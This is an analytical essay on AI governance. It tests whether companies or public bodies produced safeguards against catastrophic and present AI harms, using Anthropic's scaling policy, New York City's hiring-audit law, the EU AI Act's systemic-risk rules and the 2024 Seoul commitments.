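# Do public catastrophic-risk rules and voluntary child-safety pledges break the pattern of who produces AI safeguards?

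## What is the claimed split, and what would count as a counterexample?

AI safeguards are rules, commitments, procedures and technical measures meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Some deal with rare mass harm, such as an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped design. Others deal with harm that is already reaching particular people, such as when a biased screening program rejects a job applicant or a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. From 2019 to 2026, developers (the companies that train AI models) seemed to publish most of the safeguards against catastrophe, while legislatures, regulators, courts and campaigners seemed to produce most of the safeguards against present harm.

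That generalisation, "the split", is a hypothesis to test. Noam Kolt (2024) supported its public half, arguing in a law-review article on rare and extreme AI harms that regulatory proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly targeted immediate risks and neglected broader, longer-term ones. But Kolt did not expect developers to fill the gap. He argued that they have little reason to install adequate safeguards, because competition pushes them towards more capable systems and they do not bear the harms that are spread across society.

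The developer half of the split therefore conflicts with Kolt's prediction, unless the companies' measures turn out to have little substance. There is some reason to suspect this, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

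### The cases that made it plausible

AI developers began publishing company safety frameworks in September 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with a similar document in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these frameworks, a developer says which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when they appear. A typical framework names a way disaster could happen, sets tests for the capability that would make it possible, and specifies protections for each level of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework.

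The public side had a longer and more varied record. New York City passed a law on bias audits for hiring software in November 2021. The EU's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and enacted in 2024, put duties on "high-risk" systems, those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lists those duties: a conformity assessment before sale, good-quality data, human oversight, and monitoring after sale. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) adds Colorado's May 2024 statute against algorithmic discrimination, which the state then delayed, city bans on government use of facial recognition, and laws in nearly all US states against sexual deepfakes. Courts also contributed, as when a privacy suit against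 Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs for its facial-recognition database, ended in a $50 million settlement.

### Which harms belong on which side

Catastrophic-risk safeguards target rare mass harm, such as AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Present-harm safeguards target harm already happening to identifiable people, such as discrimination, abuse imagery or injury to young chatbot users.

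Writers put different numbers on "catastrophic". Anthropic's policy (2023) defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion. The difference matters little here, since a biased hiring tool falls far below either figure. The word "directly" matters more, because it excludes slow social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, whereas Kolt's longer-term risks include political polarisation and damage to democratic institutions. Such harms fit neither definition well, so a law against them is weak evidence for or against the split.

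Other cases are harder to classify because one measure addresses both kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of company frameworks also cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. Anthropic's policy required the company to train its models to refuse harmful requests, which protects against both would-be bioterrorists and would-be stalkers. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* argues that public spending on better science for measuring AI would help assess both present-day and speculative dangers. It makes sense to classify such measures by the harm named in their stated purpose, and to count them on both sides if both are named.

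Alternatively, the split may depend more on the type of technology than on the type of harm. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers built many of their tools for predictive systems, which do one task such as scoring applicants. An auditor can test such a system against a known target, but a general-purpose model has no single task to audit in the same way. If this explains the pattern, public bodies acted on discrimination because they already had a suitable tool. Chatbots and image generators are a useful test of this explanation because they use the newer technology and cause present harm.

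### What "produced" can mean

California's SB 53 shows that "produce" is ambiguous when applied to safeguards. Wharton's *SB 53* describes the law, which the governor signed in September 2025, as the first in the United States to focus squarely on AI safety. Because a legislature passed it, it looks like a public catastrophic-risk safeguard and a clear exception to the split. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into public accountability. If the companies devised the practice and the state made it compulsory, both had a part in producing the safeguard.

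It helps to break production into five roles:

- The initiator puts the measure on the agenda, by proposing it, demanding it or simply adopting it.
- The author of the content chooses its duties, thresholds and tests.
- The source of binding force makes it more than advice. This can be a statute, a contract, a court order or a board resolution.
- The implementer does the work that the measure calls for.
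- The enforcer checks that work and can impose a consequence if it falls short.

One body may fill several roles, and several bodies may share one. Two safeguards that fit the split well show how the scheme works.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models that existed then, which showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If a model came close to a level before the protections for that level were ready, the company would pause training. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin, so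 that a model could not cross a threshold unnoticed between tests.

Anthropic initiated the policy and described it as one it was "unilaterally adopting" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government request for responsible scaling practices. But when Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, with originating the framework that inspired the policy.

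Anthropic also had outside help in writing the text. ARC Evals advised on it and helped develop the tests for autonomous replication, and researchers with a forthcoming RAND report advised on security. The levels were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. But Anthropic chose the thresholds and the responses to them.

Anthropic's board made the policy binding by approving it, and could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. A revised version, 2.2, took effect in May 2025. Contracts were to impose similar duties on the firms that distribute Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own staff implemented the policy. Enforcement was assigned to a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who would report to the board and the trust every quarter and list any deficiencies. The policy gave no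 outside body the power to penalise a breach.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

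The central calculation is simple. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the city's worked example, an auditor finds that a tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the figure.

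The city council initiated the legislation, and Laurie Cumbo sponsored the first bill there in early 2020. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that a developer, the start-up Pymetrics, which sells AI-based job assessments, lobbied for the legislation, which favoured firms that already published fairness audits.

The council wrote the law, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules after two rounds of public comment from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. The department took the impact ratio from federal guidelines on employee selection. Private interests tried to shape the content throughout. According to Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*, the original bill required software developers to test their tools before selling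 them, but the final one moved the duty to employers. A lobby for large employers then tried, without success, to have the audits removed. In *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, Schwarz told the department on behalf of the New York Civil Liberties Union that the law fell far short of comprehensive protection.

The council made the law binding by passing the bill 38 to 4, and the mayor let it become law unsigned. Employers and the auditors they hire implement it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023 and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, with each day of unlawful use counting separately.

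Having a public enforcer did not guarantee much enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and the law may not cover a tool whose score weighs no more than some other criterion. The enforcing department relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none.

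Private organisations implemented the safeguards in both cases, as they will for nearly any safeguard on a commercial product, so implementation does little to distinguish who produced them. The cases differ most in who made the safeguards binding and who enforced them. In the first case, these were a company's board and one of its employees, and in the second, a city council and a city agency. Authorship also differed, though both sets of authors borrowed from federal standards.

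### Four readings of the split

The split can be a strong claim or a modest one, and the evidence that would sink one version leaves another standing.

| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Developers produced every catastrophic-risk safeguard; public bodies and civil society produced every present-harm safeguard | One clear exception on either side |
| Majority | The same, for most safeguards of each kind | A count in which exceptions make up half or more of either kind |
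| Authorship | Developers wrote the content of catastrophic-risk safeguards, whoever enacted them; public bodies and civil society wrote the content of present-harm ones | Catastrophic-risk rules whose main duties officials or outside experts devised, or present-harm safeguards whose content developers devised |
| First-mover | Developers acted first against catastrophe; public bodies and civil society acted first against present harm | A public catastrophic-risk measure that came before the companies' own, or a developer's present-harm measure that came before public action |

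SB 53 gets its binding force from a state. If enacting a safeguard is a way of producing it, then SB 53 is a counterexample to the exclusive reading.

No single statute can refute the majority reading, and whether that reading holds depends on what counts as one safeguard. Twelve company frameworks could count as twelve safeguards, or as one idea that twelve companies adopted. The same is true of dozens of similarly worded state deepfake laws. Safeguards also have to be counted separately for each kind of harm, because a large number of present-harm laws doesn't show who acted against catastrophe.

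The authorship reading is harder to refute, and SB 53 challenges it least. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state, international and company approaches up to June 2026, found that the more demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That resemblance does not prove authorship, because a company and a legislature may both have copied an outside expert, as Anthropic copied ARC Evals. A counterexample would be a catastrophic-risk rule with important duties that were absent from company practice when officials drafted it, and the evidence would be stronger if companies had resisted those duties. Several such rules, rather than a single exception, would make the generalisation hard to maintain.

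Whether the first-mover reading holds depends on the dates, which at first favour it. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues treat Anthropic's policy as the original example of its kind and compare it with British government guidance that appeared a month later. California's SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, five months after Anthropic's policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies it as the first bill at US state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models.

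The two baseline cases are least clear on who came first. Anthropic's policy states that its Level 2 measures overlapped substantially with commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023, two months earlier. Pymetrics was already publishing fairness audits when New York's council voted to require them, though the council's first bill dated from the year before. Whether either fact counts against the reading depends on whether "first" means the first to propose a safeguard, the first to publish a commitment to it or the first to put it into use. These can be different actors even for a single safeguard.

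## How did the EU AI Act come to regulate systemic risk from general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act is the oldest binding law among the cases that seem to break the pattern. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. But one chapter places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. It adds duties for the most capable of these models because of their "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a rough guide from the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data.

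The bill the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments added one over the next two and a half years, and it was nearly dropped a few weeks before the final deal.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each adopt a position and then have to agree on one text. They usually do so in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings in which their negotiators bargain, with the Commission taking part. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the others, within a mandate from their ambassadors. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023, when most of the talks on the AI Act took place.

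The meetings were private, apart from some photos on social media, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The best evidence of who proposed what is therefore the notes that the Spanish presidency sent to the ambassadors.

### A bill about uses, not models

The 2021 proposal followed the logic of product safety law. A company that sold an AI system for a high-risk use had to make it safe, much as a machine manufacturer must. According to Kutterer's legal history of these provisions, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be classed as high-risk. A company that supplied a ready-trained model to someone else only had to cooperate "as appropriate". This suited the models the Commission had in mind, which did one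 narrow task, such as sorting images. The proposal came before the first public generative AI tools and had no specific requirements for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*.

The Slovenian presidency of the Council expressly excluded general-purpose AI from its draft of November 2021. The French presidency's 2022 draft included it, applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council kept this approach in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency, but left the details to a later Commission act because governments disagreed about them. Kutterer points out that a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

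So the Council's Article 4b still depended on how customers used a model, and did not separately address what a very capable model might make possible. Noam Kolt's complaint that the AI Act mainly targeted immediate risks fits the 2021 and 2022 texts well.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still respond to ChatGPT.

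### Parliament's foundation-model article

Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for large models that others adapt to many purposes. Developers would have to design and test these models to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would have to disclose that content came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

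Article 28b was the first EU text to attach safety duties to a model itself, regardless of its use. But it had no upper tier, so the same duties applied to small foundation models as to the largest. Preventing catastrophe was also not its main aim. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, who said the aim was to catch problems such as language bias early in development, before they spread to products built on a model.

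### Spain's three tiers

The upper tier appears in a presidency note of 17 October 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which Spain wrote for the meeting a week later. It proposed three groups of duties:

- Every foundation model would need documentation, including the results of standard tests and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.
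- "Very capable" foundation models would also need regular red-teaming by outside testers whom a new AI Office had vetted, a system for assessing and reducing risk, and compliance checks by independent auditors.
- General-purpose systems in very wide use would need outside red-teaming and risk assessment too. Spain suggested a cut-off of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

In the note, Spain justified the middle group by citing "possible systemic risk", such as a risk to life or public health at large, or harm to democracy through massive disinformation. Spain borrowed the term from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which already required very large platforms to assess systemic risks. Kutterer finds the same structure in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, with light duties for everyone and heavier ones for the biggest. Spain also modelled the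 note's vetted testers on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

Spain proposed to identify very capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It conceded in its note that compute was a stand-in for capability, because nobody yet had reliable tools to predict or measure what such models could do. Spain gave no number, but suggested setting the threshold at the level of the best models that developers would release in 2024 or 2025. A model above the threshold would count as very capable unless its developer could show otherwise.

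Spain credited the idea to researchers. Kutterer traces it to research on AI governance, particularly a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the paper's many authors, so people at developers contributed to the idea before any government took it up.

Campaigners at RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, were asking for something similar. Their position paper, *AI Act Trilogue*, called for a separate class of "frontier models" that would initially be defined by compute and face especially strict duties. It cited the same July 2023 paper for the definition. That shared source is enough to explain the resemblance to Spain's plan, so it is hard to say whether RCG influenced the presidency.

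At the trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreement on tiers. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes this as a concession by Parliament, which gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model. The law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that in early November Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of the duties, including the power to demand access to a model. Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, reported that Parliament's lead negotiators had suggested their own criteria for identifying the most powerful models.

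### What developers wanted

European developers opposed much of this, though for differing reasons. On the day of the October trilogue, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller companies joined a trade group, the European AI Forum, in a statement rejecting the compute threshold, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023). They argued that the amount of computing behind a model had no bearing on its risk, and that a fixed number would soon be outdated and would be easy to evade.

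Their alternative was to divide models by openness. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. One that kept its model closed would need outside red-teaming, a system for reducing risks "also covering possible systemic risks", and independent audits. These were almost word for word the duties Spain had proposed for very capable models. The companies were evidently willing to accept strict rules on systemic risk as long as the rules applied only to closed models, which included those of the leading American developers.

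*Grassroots innovation in open models*, from the image-generator company Stability AI, instead objected that Parliament's text treated a powerful new model the same way as a minor adjustment to an existing one. Tiered rules could have addressed that complaint.

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, summarised the positions of developers and other groups. The French developer Mistral had complained loudly about the cost of compliance, and other developers opposed a two-tier system through DigitalEurope, an industry association. But an alliance of small and medium-sized digital firms, many of which would build on other companies' models, wanted duties on those models. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, also argued for such duties, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute. These groups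 have different concerns, and the Future of Life Institute is the best known for warning about catastrophe.

Stanford CRFM also proposed a compromise, with disclosure duties for all models and stricter ones for a "high-impact" tier. Unlike Spain, it wanted to define that tier by a model's demonstrated effect on society, such as the number of people or applications that relied on it. The choice between compute and reach was partly about which harms mattered, since counting users identifies models that may already be harming many people, while compute is a way to find those that may be able to do something new, even if few people use them yet.

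### The three-country proposal

The emerging agreement broke down in the second week of November. France and Germany asked the presidency to withdraw the rules on foundation models, arguing that they would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early. Zenner told IAPP (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*) that he would have put the chance of a deal that day at 10% at most.

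On 18 November, Germany, France and Italy (2023) circulated a joint paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part was that every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing its model. The codes could follow principles the G7 had agreed. The three governments mainly argued that the risks of AI lay in its applications and not in the technology itself. Adopting that view would have returned the Act to the logic of 2021. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that the three governments wanted no sanctions at first.

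If they had succeeded, the EU's rules on these models would have fitted the split closely, because developers would have written most of the content and carried it out with little outside enforcement.

The next day, the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). By 27 November, the negotiators had met again without progress. On 28 November, Spain sent the ambassadors another Council of the European Union note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), with a full draft of the articles.

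Spain described the new draft as containing "only very limited obligations" and gave codes of practice a central place in it, but the draft kept two tiers. A model would enter the upper tier if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU, or if the AI Office decided it was equivalent. The developer of an upper-tier model would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

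The October plan's vetted outside testers and independent auditors had disappeared in the six weeks when the three governments mounted their opposition. This suggests that the opposition had some effect, even though it failed to remove the tier. Stanford CRFM still called for outside audits in its own proposal, published three days later.

### The December deal

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. The negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on police use of AI, and announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models had prevailed over the three governments' wish to replace the rules with codes. The deal kept codes as a way for developers to comply with the rules.

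This was an agreement on principles, as Morrison Foerster noted, and officials still had to draft much of the wording. Parliament approved the finished text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP between the draft of 28 November and the deal. Kutterer reports that the negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26, but does not attribute the final one to anyone. The EU's final threshold was a tenth of the one in the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above 10^26.

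Some critics thought the threshold was still too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, a response two days after the deal, law professor Hacker (2023) estimated that it caught only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models. He wanted a threshold of 10^24, which would have added the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard at the time. He argued that smaller models could also help with malware or biological and chemical terrorism, and that the deal left their developers with little more than transparency and copyright duties. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of the budget for developing a model of that size.

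### What the law requires

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. Kutterer calls this definition tautological because the definitions of the capabilities and the risks depend on each other.

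Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the cost of training. The number of business users was an automatic trigger in the November draft but is now one of these criteria, so a model's capability counts for more than how many businesses use it.

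A developer with a model in the upper tier has four main duties under Article 55:

- It must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses and documenting the results.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities, along with possible remedies.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

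The November draft had required every general-purpose developer to evaluate its models. The final law reserves that duty for the upper tier.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. According to the European Union's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until the EU has a formal technical standard. A developer that follows neither must satisfy the Commission by other means. American companies also come under these rules if they want to operate in the EU market, according to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a guide by Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND.

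The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission adopted guidelines on who must meet them (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). They took effect before the Act's main protections against present harm, the high-risk rules, which the EU later postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 (IAPP, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*).

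### Working out the threshold

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

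The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. It is only 38% of the compute limit in the November draft. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the final threshold but well above the one Hacker wanted.

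The test can also miss differences in ability, because halving the parameters and doubling the data leaves the compute in the formula unchanged. Kutterer notes that smaller models with more and better data could already outperform larger ones in 2023, and expected any compute threshold to become less useful over time. The European AI Forum had made much the same point. Article 51 addresses this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

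### Who produced the rules

Public bodies filled most of the five roles. Parliament initiated safety duties for models, and the Spanish presidency initiated the tier for systemic risk, while researchers and campaigners pressed for similar measures. Parliament and the Council made the duties binding by passing the regulation. Developers implement the duties, and the Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but has had this power only since August 2026.

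This is enough to refute the exclusive reading, on which developers produced every safeguard against catastrophe.

It is less clear who produced the Act's safeguards. Officials and legislators wrote the articles, drawing on EU platform law and academic work. Several developers resisted the central features, and three governments nearly removed them, partly on those developers' behalf. That history makes it hard to call the Act codification, in which a legislature turns what companies already do into a legal duty. Yet the policy Anthropic published in September 2023 already centered on testing models for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks and securing the models, all of which the Act requires. The Act added a public regulator that can bring a model under the rules against its developer's wishes and fine the developer for a breach. Because Article 55 is brief, much of the practical content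 depended on who would write the code of practice.

Who acted first also depends on whether the comparison is limited to measures that specifically address catastrophe. Parliament's article came three months before Anthropic's policy but did not single out catastrophe. Spain's tier, which did address large-scale risks to life, came a month after the policy.

### Is systemic risk the same as catastrophic risk?

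Someone defending the split could reply that these are not really catastrophic-risk rules, because the legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Recital 110 in the preamble of the European Union (2024) regulation lists major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as systemic risks, but also effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Discrimination is a standard example of present harm, and the split predicts that public bodies will act against it.

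The drafting history weakens this reply. Spain's October note referred to risks to life and public health at large, and its November draft defined systemic risk in terms of serious damage to the economy and society, including risks to national security and public health. That definition left out fundamental rights, which appear in the text negotiators agreed in December, when the tier, the compute test and most of the duties were already in place. The recital also covers lower barriers to developing weapons, stronger cyberattack capabilities, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. These are close to the threats that company safety frameworks address.

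The definition of systemic risk also steers the Act towards catastrophic risks, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Kutterer examined the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 and found that most of them, including bias, had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, ordinary bias would therefore not qualify as systemic, despite the recital. The compute test has the same effect, since a small model can discriminate as readily as a large one but will normally fall outside the upper tier.

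Even so, the Act names both catastrophic harms, such as those from biological weapons, and other harms, such as disinformation. Judged by its stated purpose, the systemic-risk tier therefore counts as a safeguard against both. It is still a public safeguard against catastrophe, but a less pure example than a law that covers only weapons and loss of control. Article 55 does not rank the two kinds of harm, so a developer could in principle meet its duties while doing more work on disinformation than on biological weapons.

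## Who produced the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, governments or companies?

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit the two governments were hosting in Seoul. The commitments had no legal force. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and, as a last resort, to hold back a model whose risks it could not control. Governments had asked for these promises, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks.

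Governments had collected voluntary promises from AI developers before Seoul. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, on matters such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-made content. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Also in September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a November summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a critic at MIRI, a research institute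 concerned with loss of control over AI, called most of the British requests "fine asks" but found none of the companies' policies close to adequate.

### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The commitments' three outcomes are that companies should manage the risks of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) effectively, be accountable for developing them safely, and be suitably open with outsiders, including governments, about their approach.

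The Seoul text contains eight numbered commitments. A company must assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It must also monitor how close its models come to those thresholds and describe the protections that will keep them below. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no protections can do this.

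The companies undertook to publish all this in a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The companies also kept some discretion. Their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. They can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them, and no outside body is responsible for checking compliance.

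The first 16 signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies had joined by February 2025: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

### Where the text came from

Public accounts differ on who created the commitments. The UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says that the UK and South Korean governments "secured" them. In the same release, South Korea's science minister said that the companies had established them in collaboration with the governments. AGORA classes the document as proposed by a private company.

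Earlier documents are better evidence of who produced the commitments. When the companies published their policies before Bletchley, the UK Government issued a companion paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The main elements of the Seoul text appear both in that paper and in what companies had already adopted or promised.

| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British paper, October 2023 | Company policy or pledge, 2023 |
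|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Assess risks before development and deployment, then keep monitoring | Anthropic's tests every three months and after each fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Specify risk thresholds in advance | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above a threshold | Prepare to pause if the agreed protections are missing | Anthropic's promise to pause training until protections are ready |
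| Assign internal roles and responsibilities | Set up internal governance and outside verification | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Follow eight "current best practices" | Six of the paper's nine processes | The eight White House commitments |

The eight best practices match the White House commitments one for one, in the same order.

The British officials wrote that their paper collected practices that some companies were already using and that academics and civil society were discussing. They also said that the paper was not government policy and that companies were best placed to decide what applied to them.

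The central idea is older than the British paper and Anthropic's policy. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer should name the capabilities it was not yet prepared to handle safely, and stop advancing if it reached them before its protections were ready. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk given around the time of the Paris summit, that METR had formulated the idea in early 2023 with advisers such as Paul Christiano. Anthropic credited METR with inspiring its policy.

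The British paper was stricter than the Seoul text in some respects. It recommended thresholds specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed them. It also recommended outside verification, such as independent audits. The Seoul signatories only have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

So the governments contributed little new content, but they supplied a common text, a deadline and a public occasion for signing. The British government also helped companies write their frameworks. In November 2024, its AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference near San Francisco for about 100 invited guests. Signatories could bring drafts for comment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. METR was advising many companies directly.

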